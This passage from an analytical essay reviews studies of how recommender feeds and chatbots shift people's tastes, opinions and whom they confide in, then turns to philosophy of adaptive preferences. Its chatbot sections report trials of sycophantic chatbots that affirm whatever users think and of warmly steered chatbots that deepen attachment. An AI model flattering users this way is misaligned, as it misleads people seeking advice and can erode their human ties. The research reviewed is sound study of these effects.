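Listeners' breadth seemed fairly stable. Scores from July 2018 correlated at 0.72 with scores a month later and at 0.56 with scores a year later, which Anderson and colleagues take as evidence of a lasting trait. But they had converted each score into a rank among equally active listeners. Ranks wouldn't change if everyone's listening narrowed by the same amount, so the finding doesn't rule out a general narrowing. It also doesn't rule out a change in taste, since someone could keep the same rank while moving from folk to techno.

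In a one-week experiment with 540,000 users of the free service, Anderson and colleagues also varied how Spotify ranked songs within seven playlists. Ranking songs by similarity to a person's past listening, instead of by popularity, increased plays by 26% among narrow listeners and 10% among broad ones. Narrow listeners are easier to serve in the short run, which fits the incentive to shift users' tastes discussed earlier. But narrow listeners are also more likely to leave, so a company that looks further ahead has some reason not to narrow its users' tastes.

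Other music studies suggest that the effect depends on the listener and on what they would otherwise have heard. *Follow the guides* (2021) found that algorithmic recommendations and human editors' picks can have opposite effects on the variety of someone's listening, depending on the type of user. The study also compared streaming histories with popular French radio stations, which usually repeated songs more than the listeners did. Someone who would otherwise have listened to the radio might therefore hear less repetition when streaming, even if they often replay the same songs.

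*Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people who adopted Spotify listened to a larger set of music. Their listening also became less like other people's, even after adjusting for this expansion, and the effects grew over time. The accumulation view predicts this growth, but adopting Spotify also gives people a huge new catalogue to explore, so the recommender is only part of the change.

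### Short videos and the newest logs

Researchers outside the companies have little recent data to repeat these studies with. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) identifies only two large public datasets that follow people's repeated purchases or listening over time. One contains online purchases by 5,027 people in the United States, and the other contains the listening histories of 992 Last.fm users. The paper's music simulations use data from 2006 to 2008, long before short-video feeds became common.

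*A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) covers a more relevant kind of app, but its analysis of narrowing spans only seven days. It calculates the share of all video categories each user has seen and compares it with the median user's share. By this measure, narrowing stayed about constant among people who watched at least three videos a day and increased among people who watched fewer. The increase may be an artifact of the measure, because someone who watches two videos a day can see at most 14 categories in a week, however varied their interests are.

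*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that TikTok users may see a narrow range of videos in one session but a diverse range over a longer period, so the period a study covers can reverse its conclusion about narrowing. As people kept using the app, it recommended videos with fewer and fewer likes, and people spent more time watching. The researchers think TikTok was learning its users' niche interests, but the data would look the same if users were acquiring those interests from TikTok.

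Bots can help show whether a feed narrows because of the recommender or because the user's tastes change, since a bot's interests stay fixed. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), Baumann, Arora and colleagues had bots with different interests use the "For You" feed. TikTok showed the bots more of what matched their interests, and the variety of content gradually declined, so a feed can narrow over time without any change in taste. The more strongly TikTok amplified matching content, the less the bots engaged with hashtags they hadn't seen before.

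A narrow feed can also persist when a user tries to leave it. *PersonaAct* (2026) used simulated people to measure how easily users could escape an established pattern of recommendations on Chinese video platforms, with higher scores meaning an easier escape. On Bilibili, two of the simulated people scored 0.34 and 0.27. On Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, one scored 0.29 and the other 0.11. If real users have the same difficulty, some logs will record old interests long after the person has lost them.

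### Experiments with recommendations

Randomly assigning recommendations removes the difference between people who follow them and people who don't. Holtz and colleagues analysed an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, the app's home page showed them ten podcasts to try. For some users, an algorithm picked the podcasts based mainly on their music listening. The others saw the podcasts most popular among people of their age, gender and country.

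In an experiment by Holtz and colleagues, personalised picks increased the number of people who streamed a podcast by 36%. Among people who streamed at least one, the diversity of what they streamed, measured by entropy, was 11.5% lower with personalised picks. This comparison could mislead because the extra listeners might have had narrower interests anyway. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast in either group, and found a similar drop of 11.3%. Listeners also became more different from one another.

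Personalisation may have affected what people looked for themselves. On the home page, the entropy of people's podcast listening, a measure of its breadth, was 18% lower in the personalised group. In other parts of the app, which the experiment had not changed, it was 3% lower. But after the experiment ended, the differences in breadth and in the number of podcasts streamed shrank quickly, and some disappeared.

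This is good evidence that a brief change in recommendations needn't have a lasting effect, but weak evidence about the effect of a year of recommendations. The app stopped showing the ten picks as soon as someone streamed or followed any podcast, and it never updated them in response to what the person did. Those who streamed a podcast only because of the personalised picks averaged about 1.5 streams, too few for most of them to have formed a habit.

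With so few streams, the measure also depends heavily on how podcasters label their shows. Holtz and colleagues divided each stream equally among a show's categories, so a single episode gives an entropy of 1.39 if its show has four categories and 0 if it has one. They acknowledge they can't tell how much of the narrowing came from people choosing shows with fewer labels.

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports different results from an experiment on the Canadian website of a large retailer. For two weeks in August 2013, the site showed some visitors products that similar customers had viewed or bought, and showed a control group no recommendations. The experiment covered 1.1 million visitors and 82,290 products.

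Recommendations made sales across the whole shop more concentrated, but individual customers' choices did not clearly narrow. People discovered new kinds of product, and similar people discovered the same ones. Recommendations increased sales of niche products, but these products lost market share because popular products gained even more. The finding about individuals is tentative because only 16,774 visitors bought anything, averaging about 2.5 items each.

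On Spotify, personalisation narrowed each person's listening and made listeners differ more from one another. In the shop, it left the range of each customer's choices about the same but concentrated overall sales on fewer products. Holtz and colleagues attribute such disagreements to differences in algorithms, settings and measures. The comparison groups probably matter too. Spotify's control group saw a list of popular podcasts, which already steered similar people towards the same shows, so a personalised list was bound to look more varied across users. The shop's control group had no list. An experiment that compares two recommenders can't show what people would have chosen without either.

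### Switching a political feed on and off

In experiments on social media feeds, researchers can survey people's opinions directly instead of inferring preferences from clicks. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, these users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), which had people use each type of feed on Twitter/X for a week, also found that the feed affected their behaviour more than their perceptions.

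A more targeted change to a feed can affect feelings quickly. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. For ten days, they showed more or fewer of these posts to 1,256 people. This altered how people felt about the opposing party, and seeing more such posts immediately increased sadness and anger. The study doesn't show how long these effects lasted.

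All these experiments started with people who already used an algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues could also study what happens when someone starts using one, because in 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who completed the experiment had been using the chronological feed. The researchers paid everyone to stay on their randomly assigned feed for seven weeks.

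The table gives the averages at the end. "Republican priorities" is the average share of each person's priority policy issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. The other rows give the percentage of people with each view.

| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
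| Called investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

In the first two columns, the people who switched the algorithm on gave more conservative answers to all three questions. In the last two, switching it off made almost no difference. On an index of all the questions about policies and current news, switching it on moved opinion 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved opinion 0.02 SD in the same direction, which is indistinguishable from zero.

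The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views barely changed. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility between the parties. News organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. The share of conservative posts changed less, from about 15% to 17%.

### What the X experiment means for reversibility

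The experiment measured the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off in different people, so no one was followed through both changes. People who deliberately choose a chronological feed may react to an algorithm differently from those who have kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry between the two effects after adjusting for characteristics such as age and education, but they accept that differences in personality, such as a desire for control, could still contribute to it.

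Switching the algorithm off may have had no detectable effect because the algorithm had never influenced its regular users, or because it had and their views were slow to return. The reported P value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 SD for switching off, which excludes a quick and full reversal of 0.12 SD. A slow return is harder to exclude. Suppose the algorithm had previously moved its regular users by 0.12 SD and they kept 83% of the shift each month, the rate estimated earlier from the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Seven weeks without the algorithm would then have moved them back by only about 0.03 SD, which this experiment would probably have missed.

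The accounts that people started following under the algorithm, and kept following, may help explain the missing reversal. Gauthier and colleagues calculated that, at the end of the experiment, a chronological feed would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had not. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) similarly models turning off the algorithm as spreading attention more evenly among the accounts a user already engages with, without changing which accounts those are.

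An auditor applying the per-interaction test could therefore wrongly conclude that the change is easy to undo. Switching the feed back restores the original order of posts but not the original list of accounts a person follows, and people may not remember which of them the algorithm introduced.

The results in the table also hint that the shift may happen within weeks and then level off. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along. If the effect kept growing for years, we might expect long-term users to hold more conservative views than the newcomers, unless the long-term users had started out more liberal. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two groups differed from the start and the researchers didn't measure these opinions before the experiment.

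### Telling a changed taste from a changed menu

Removing the recommender is a useful test, but the result depends on what else stays in place. According to Gauthier and colleagues, political polarisation fell in a 2018 experiment in which people stopped using Facebook, but not in a 2020 experiment that replaced only the feed's algorithm. The different years complicate the comparison, but one possible explanation is that people who leave Facebook also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow. If so, part of what looks like a lasting change of opinion depends on continued exposure to those posts.

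In a hypothetical example, jazz makes up 30% of a listener's plays before they start using a recommender and 60% a year later, while the share stays at 30% in a control group without the recommender. To separate the possibilities, researchers first turn off the recommender but leave the listener's saved playlists alone. Later, they offer the listener and the control group the same selection of unfamiliar songs.

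| What changed during the year | Share of jazz with the recommender off but playlists kept | Share of jazz chosen from the identical selection |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the recommender showed | 30% | 30% |
| What it showed and what the listener saved | 50% | 30% |
| The listener's taste | 50% | 50% |

If a recommender has changed only what a listener is offered, turning it off will reveal this, because the listener's choices return as soon as the earlier menu does. Turning it off can't distinguish a change in taste from a habit. A listener who still plays a lot of jazz may have come to like it, or may just be playing a playlist from last winter. Offering listeners the same selection of unfamiliar songs separates these cases. The songs need to be unfamiliar because people may otherwise pick ones they recognise from the recommender.

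The researchers should repeat the test with both groups some months later, to see whether a changed taste fades once the recommendations stop.

Some companies have already created control groups that could allow such a test after years of exposure. Twitter kept nearly two million randomly chosen daily active accounts on a chronological feed without personalisation. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used these accounts to study what the algorithm showed people, and found that it amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. The paper didn't examine whether the two groups' opinions had diverged. Spotify also left a group of users out of experiments on its home page, and Holtz and colleagues excluded them from their analysis.

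A company with this kind of control group could offer the same selection to those users and to ordinary users, and compare what they choose. Because the company had assigned users to the two groups at random, a difference in their choices would be evidence that the recommender had changed people's tastes, unless it had also affected which kinds of people left.

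## Whether chatbots change whom people turn to

Researchers can ask people directly whether they would rather confide in an AI or a person, whereas studies of recommenders often have to infer tastes from clicks. Trials lasting up to a month have found that personal conversations with a chatbot can shift people's preference towards confiding in AI, usually by a modest amount. In a trial that measured the preference every week, the shift appeared early and then persisted.

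### After one conversation

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or with another participant. In two experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, regardless of their preference. Each pair texted for five minutes, and participants knew whether their partner was an AI. Afterwards, participants said whether they would choose an AI or a human stranger the next time they had a significant emotional experience. The analysis covered 944 people.

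| Partner in the conversation | Wanted AI beforehand | Would choose AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 68% | 70% |
| A person | 62% | 46% |

Shi and colleagues take the 25-point gap in the last column as evidence that talking with an AI makes people more likely to choose one again. But the middle column, which follows from the group sizes they report, shows that about 6 points of the gap existed before anyone had talked. People who then talked with an AI moved towards AI by only about 2 points, while those who talked with a person moved towards people by about 17.

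The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the later question offered "a human stranger" instead of another participant. The experiments also had no group that talked with no one. Still, they support the idea that a brief chat with a stranger makes people more willing to confide in strangers at least as well as they support the idea that a chatbot makes people less willing to.

The partner had a similar effect whether people had wanted an AI or a person. So the main explanation can't be that choosing something makes people like it more, as laboratory experiments suggest it can. Choice did affect how people experienced the conversation. Those who had asked for the AI and got it rated its empathy higher than people rated a human partner's, while those who had wanted a person but got the AI did not. A language model scored the AI's messages as equally empathetic in both cases.

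### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues also analyse a 28-day trial with 981 people, run with OpenAI, that Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) first reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Participants talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. One group received a personal subject each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Another received a non-personal subject, such as how historical events had shaped modern technology, and a third could talk about anything.

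On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could choose both an AI and a person.

| Daily subject | Would choose AI, day 1 | Day 28 | Would choose a person, day 1 | Day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

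Shi and colleagues write in their summary that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal, but people who could talk about anything moved towards AI nearly as far as those with personal subjects. Preferences stayed the same only in the group with non-personal subjects. The group with personal subjects was the only one in which the share who would choose a person fell clearly more than it did in the non-personal group.

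The groups started at different levels by chance, and the analysis adjusted for this. Talking with a chatbot every day is therefore not enough to change whom people would confide in, and the effect also depends on what they talk about.

The personal group moved only slightly further towards AI than the group that could talk about anything, even though an automated classifier counted 43% of its conversations as emotional support, compared with 10% in the other group. The effect may level off as people have more of these conversations. Another possible explanation is that people who raise a problem because they want help with it respond differently from people who discuss their feelings because a researcher has asked them to.

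The trial can't show when the shift happened, because participants answered the question only at the start and the end. The sample may also exaggerate the shift, because people who disliked confiding in a chatbot had a good reason to drop out. The researchers excluded more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, many for skipping daily conversations or surveys.

Fang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people given personal subjects to discuss ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Willingness to confide in an AI is therefore distinct from emotional dependence on it.

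People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. However, participants decided how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to longer conversations instead of the other way round. Across the whole trial, people's contact with others fell slightly. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain this, because the trial had no group without a chatbot for comparison.

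### Chatbots that always agree

A chatbot is sycophantic if it affirms whatever the user thinks. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such affirmation affects people's closest relationships. The main trial divided 1,364 participants into four groups. Over three weeks, three of the groups had 12 conversations with a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. They discussed personal problems where simple agreement could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship or keep neglecting sleep. The fourth group used no chatbot.

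Each week, people in the three chatbot groups reported how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They remained slightly more inclined to ask friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points narrower on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). People with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with other people as the neutral group, but were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7 (d = 0.20). Either effect would move someone from the middle of the group past about 58% of its members.

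These figures measure the effect of sycophancy, not of using a chatbot. If three weeks with the neutral chatbot also changed whom people would ask for advice, the comparison would not detect it. The group without a chatbot can't show whether this happened because its members answered no weekly questions.

The narrower preference gap between AI and close others appeared early and persisted through all three weeks. People felt increasingly understood by their chatbot over those weeks, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version. The chatbot could not have been drawing on earlier conversations, because the researchers wiped its memory after each one. Only the growing sense of being understood looks like accumulation, and it is an opinion about the chatbot rather than a preference for it over people.

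A separate experiment with 592 people suggests that affirmation can work quickly. Each participant named someone they would normally ask about a problem, then discussed the problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected that it would take more effort to make the person they had named understand (d = 0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). These effects were about as large as those after twelve conversations in the three-week trial, though the two studies used different questions.

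### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

People sometimes keep wanting things they enjoy less and less, such as another hour on their phone. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) investigated whether this happens with chatbots that behave like friends. They used steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait. The trait was relationship-seeking, which included humour, shows of emotion and interest in getting closer to the user.

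The researchers set the vector at one of five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). In their main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and the rest debated British policies.

Attachment to the chatbot and intentions to seek AI companionship were highest at a warmth of +0.5 and lower at +1, possibly because people found an extremely affectionate machine off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical model from 2025 behaved like their chatbot at about +0.28. If this pattern holds for other models, making that typical model a little warmer would increase attachment, but making it much warmer could reduce it.

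People's enjoyment of the warm versions fell over time, while their desire for them grew. In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the warm versions and partly because they grew to like the cold ones. But people were on average 6 points sadder when each week's conversations with a warm version ended, and this sadness increased over the month. At the end, people with a warm version were also 5.8 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future.

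The growing sadness is weak evidence of a gradual build-up. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, and they were asked whether they were sad that the week's conversations were over. Kirk and colleagues also classified each person by how their answers changed, and found that 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked with a warm version instead of a cold one.

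People's sense of being understood also fell over the four weeks, and fell faster with the warmer versions. Ibrahim and colleagues found the opposite, so the clearest sign of accumulation in one trial was reversed in the other. The trials used different models, questions and subjects, any of which could explain the disagreement.

In a second trial by Kirk and colleagues, 1,506 people had only one session with the chatbot and answered the question about future companionship about a month later. The warm versions had no detectable effect on their answers. This may be because intentions build up with repeated conversations, or because any effect faded during the month. The people who talked every weekday had answered immediately after their last conversation. To separate repetition from fading, researchers would need to question some people immediately after a single conversation and others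 a month after their twentieth.

Wanting more AI companionship also doesn't imply wanting less human company. Kirk and colleagues didn't ask people to choose between the two, and the warm versions had no detectable effect on loneliness and social connection after a month.

### Trials that found little or no change

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either talking with Replika, a popular companion app, or, as a control, playing word games. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ detectably in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

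In the first two weeks, the Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to than the word-game players did. On day 7, they averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.46 for the players. The difference had disappeared by day 21. A chatbot that was replacing people might be expected to weaken this wish, so the early difference may be evidence against replacement. But it could also mean that the conversations left users feeling in need of something.

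Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had continued using it, compared with 62% of the word-game players. This result, which is based on reported rather than intended use, is evidence against the idea that three weeks with a companion app is usually enough to create a habit. However, the participants had not sought out a companion, and people who download one because they are lonely may respond differently.

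The trial was too small to rule out modest effects. With 155 people completing the trial, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 SD, more than twice the size of the effects that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Guingrich and Graziano also describe an earlier study in which 118 people had seven conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks. Participants became less attracted to it and told it less about themselves. Familiarity therefore doesn't always bring people closer to a chatbot, though Mitsuku was much less capable than current ones.

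The longest follow-up, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026), surveyed 114 people a year after they took part in a five-week experiment in 2024. Researchers had asked some of them to talk with an AI about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, and the rest to use AI as they normally would. After correction for multiple comparisons, the groups did not differ detectably in loneliness, dependence on AI or how much they used it for company.

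This suggests that five weeks of emotional conversations don't start a self-reinforcing change in most people. The evidence is limited, since a sample this size would reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. Both groups could also use AI however they liked during the intervening year, which may have made them more alike.

Suh and colleagues found larger differences between individuals than between the groups. People who had turned to AI for company or escape in 2024 reported more trouble controlling their use in 2025. Their motives were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.75 between the two years for overall motivation. The correlation could be this high even if everyone's motivation had changed by the same amount, but it suggests that some people who rely heavily on AI were already inclined to do so and did not drift into it.

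In *Tailored to you*, participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for five days. Two of the three groups became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. The third group's chatbot used answers from a questionnaire to personalise its replies, and that group did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts. But everyone in the study talked with an AI, so the study can't show how comfortable they would have been after five days without one.

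### Learning what AI is good for

A shift towards AI could be a sensible response to experience. Someone who has never discussed a problem with a chatbot can only guess how helpful it will be, and if it turns out better than expected, they have a reason to use it again. This is still an induced shift by the definition used here, because it would not have happened without the system, but it is no more worrying than coming to prefer another kind of service after a good experience with it.

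Several findings fit this explanation. In the five-minute experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who had wanted a human partner but got an AI came to rate the AI's emotional support as highly as people who had wanted an AI did from the start. People who talked with a stranger also found their partner less judgemental than they had feared. In the 28-day trial, people who discussed non-personal subjects with a chatbot learned little about how it handles personal ones, and their preferences barely changed. Most of the people who tried Replika stopped using it, as they would if they had learned that it didn't suit them.

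Learning would also produce an early shift that levels off. Suppose someone judges a chatbot by averaging their experiences of it, with their first impression counting as much as one conversation. If every conversation is equally good, they will be four fifths of the way to their final opinion after four conversations. The table compares this with equal pushes that fade at different rates, for someone who has 12 conversations in three weeks and then none for the next three weeks.

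| What produces the shift | Share of the final shift present after 4 of 12 conversations | Share left after three weeks without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from experience | 87% | 100% |
| Equal pushes, half the shift fades between conversations | 94% | 0% |
| Equal pushes, a tenth fades between conversations | 48% | 28% |
| Equal pushes, nothing fades | 33% | 100% |

The preference gap in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues looks most like the first two rows, although the effect is so small that a doubling between the first and third weeks might have been hard to detect. As with other shifts that level off, only a survey some weeks after the trial would show which of the two rows fits.

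However, someone who learns that a chatbot makes them feel understood may wrongly conclude that it gives better advice than their sister. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people rated the sycophantic chatbot much higher than the neutral one for validation (d = 0.73), but no higher for practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07). When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that its advice was the most useful. Their choice is an informed one if they want comfort, but may be a mistake if they want to know whether to leave their job.

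The steering-vector trial is harder to explain as learning. People who used a warm version of the chatbot became more interested in AI companionship, although they found it no more helpful than a cold version, enjoyed it less over time and showed no measurable improvement in wellbeing. They may have valued the company for its own sake, which helpfulness ratings wouldn't capture. Still, someone only updating their opinion of the chatbot would usually want it less as they enjoyed it less.

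In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk with a new, generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, participants' views of the new chatbot had begun to converge on their views of their own companion. People may therefore carry a preference from one AI product to the next, although the views could also have converged because the two chatbots behaved alike.

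A trial could separate learning from other kinds of drift by varying a chatbot's warmth and the quality of its advice independently. Each participant would get a chatbot that is either warm or cold and gives either good or mediocre advice. If people are learning where to get good advice, their preferences should depend on the quality of the advice. If warmth alone shifts their preferences, even when they are asking for advice and not comfort, the shift is not a response to how good the advice is.

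Comparing preferences across tasks would be another way to distinguish learning from a general attachment to AI. In the 28-day trial, participants said whom they would choose in seven situations, including casual conversation, making plans and getting help with a task. If people are learning what AI does well, they should choose it more often for those things and less often for what it does badly, whereas a general attachment would raise the share choosing AI in all seven situations.

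Researchers could also give participants relevant information they lacked, for example by showing users of a sycophantic chatbot that it would have agreed just as warmly if they had taken the opposite side. People who had mistaken agreement for understanding should then turn to it less. Those who still preferred it might knowingly want reassurance, or their preference might no longer depend on their reasons for it.

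None of these tests would show whether chatbots change what people expect from one another. A study could test this by having the same trained listener talk with people who had spent a month with a chatbot and people who had not. If the chatbot users rated their conversations with the listener lower, their standards for human conversation would have risen. If both groups gave equal ratings but the chatbot users still preferred an AI, their view of AI would have changed without their standards for people rising. The lower social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found is a hint of higher standards, but their participants rated different friends and different conversations.

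Such trials should also record whom people contact when something goes wrong. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only what people said they would do. Such answers may overstate or understate how often people turn to the AI. For example, someone who chose a friend on the questionnaire may open the app instead because it is midnight.

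## Which self should judge a changed preference

When someone's preferences drift, their earlier self may reject the change and their later self may welcome it. Both may be sincere, so better data on what each wants won't show which one should decide.

In an invented case, Ruth is 30, talks over her worries with friends, and would hate to confide in software. She starts using a chatbot for recipes, then for trouble at work. Two years later, she would rather discuss almost anything personal with it than with her friends, whom she sees about once a month, and she is content. As with the reader and the hundred evenings, every step passed the per-interaction test. Ruth would now turn down her old life, but two years ago she would have turned down this one if someone had offered it to her all at once.

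### When wants adjust to what is possible

In a fable by La Fontaine, a starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes and says they are too green. Elster, in *Sour grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), uses the fox to question the idea that a just society is one that satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox seems to do him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced that he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest is a poor reason for keeping them from him. Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people form by adjusting to their options in this way.

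Elster distinguishes this adjustment, which happens without the fox noticing, from character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own wants. A Buddhist who works at wanting less, for example, knows what they are doing and why. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that only character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences. The fox, by contrast, may despise the grapes he can't reach and still love any he can.

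Ruth's change is not a case of sour grapes if her friends are as available as ever, but it could become one. As she calls them less, they call her less, and by the second year an evening with a friend may take a fortnight to arrange. If she then decides that friends were always hard work, she is adjusting to a shortage that her use of the chatbot helped to create. One way to test this would be to make friends easy to see again. If two old friends moved in next door and she soon preferred their company, her preference for the chatbot had depended on the shortage, whereas if she still chose the chatbot, the preference had some other cause.

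LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* calls this phenomenon a common reason for rejecting happiness as an account of well-being. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who discusses the problem in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), looks at what people are able to do and be, including whether they can form ties with others, rather than how satisfied they feel. By that standard, Ruth could be content and still be badly off. Her choice isn't enough to show that something is wrong, though, as long as she is still able to keep up her friendships.

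Serene Khader objects to accounts, including Nussbaum's, that portray women with adaptive preferences as mere victims of their cultures. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader sees people living under oppression as agents who choose reasonably among few options. She faults their adaptive preferences because they don't lead to flourishing lives, not because the people lack autonomy. For Ruth, this would mean asking whether her life is going well, without first deciding that the chatbot has taken over her will. Terlazzo's approach in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (2016) would be to examine the options Ruth had rather than the one she came to prefer.

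Someone still has to define a flourishing life or an adequate set of options, and Ruth may disagree with their definition. Some people do very well with less company than she has. Many philosophers would therefore rather let the person concerned judge, but then they have to decide which version of her to ask.

### The earlier self and the later self

The best argument for letting the earlier Ruth judge is that the chatbot had no part in forming her opinion. People sometimes also want their earlier wishes to bind them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food. If the assistant obeys, her earlier instruction to refuse such requests serves no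 purpose.

The main objection is that the earlier self may not know what she is rejecting. The philosopher L. A. Paul has studied transformative experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that they teach people what something is like, which they could not have learned without experiencing it, and change their core preferences or life goals. Falling in love for the first time does both. Ruth had never confided in a chatbot, so her horror at the idea was partly a guess. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman 2015) quotes Paul's definition, which requires an experience that substantially revises someone's core preferences. No single evening with the chatbot did that to Ruth, though two years of them may have, so she never faced a momentous choice that might have made her stop and think.

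Giving the earlier self a veto would also block changes that most people welcome. Tomašev and colleagues draw on Paul's work to argue that holding people to their current values may prevent the experiences through which values often change.

The later Ruth has tried both lives and has to live this one. Thaler and Sunstein's test for a good nudge is that it should make people better off "as judged by themselves", and on a common reading, that means her opinion is the one that counts. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, argues that in many cases it doesn't matter whether people are asked before or after the nudge. Luke wants to take his heart medication but forgets, so he is glad of his doctor's text messages. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and he is grateful when gruesome pictures on the packet make him quit. Sunstein thinks cases like Ted's are common too, and in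 his informal survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had some problem with self-control.

The test works less well when the nudge creates the preference. Sunstein imagines Mary, whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and has no wish to switch. If her employer had enrolled her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that one just as much. She is better off, as judged by herself, whichever plan she gets. Sunstein accepts that the employer must then look directly at her welfare, or at what well-informed people pick when they have to choose actively. The test still rules out plans Mary would dislike. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about transformative experiences, where people might be happy either way. If Ruth would have been equally content with her friends, her contentment with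 the chatbot is no evidence that she gained by the change.

The economist Robert Sugden disputes the description of these cases. Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes a reply in which Sugden says that Sunstein goes astray by thinking of nudges as causing changes in preference. Sugden also denies that people have latent preferences beneath their choices. On his view, Ruth might prefer the chatbot when her phone is in her hand and her friends when they are sitting across the table, with no further fact about which she really prefers.

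A deeper objection is that the later Ruth, like the reader looking back from the hundredth evening, judges the change by preferences it gave her. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, illustrates this with Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus that will very probably cause any child she conceives now to develop an aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, since waiting would have given her a different one. But that future gladness is a bad reason not to wait.

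### Weighing the selves against each other

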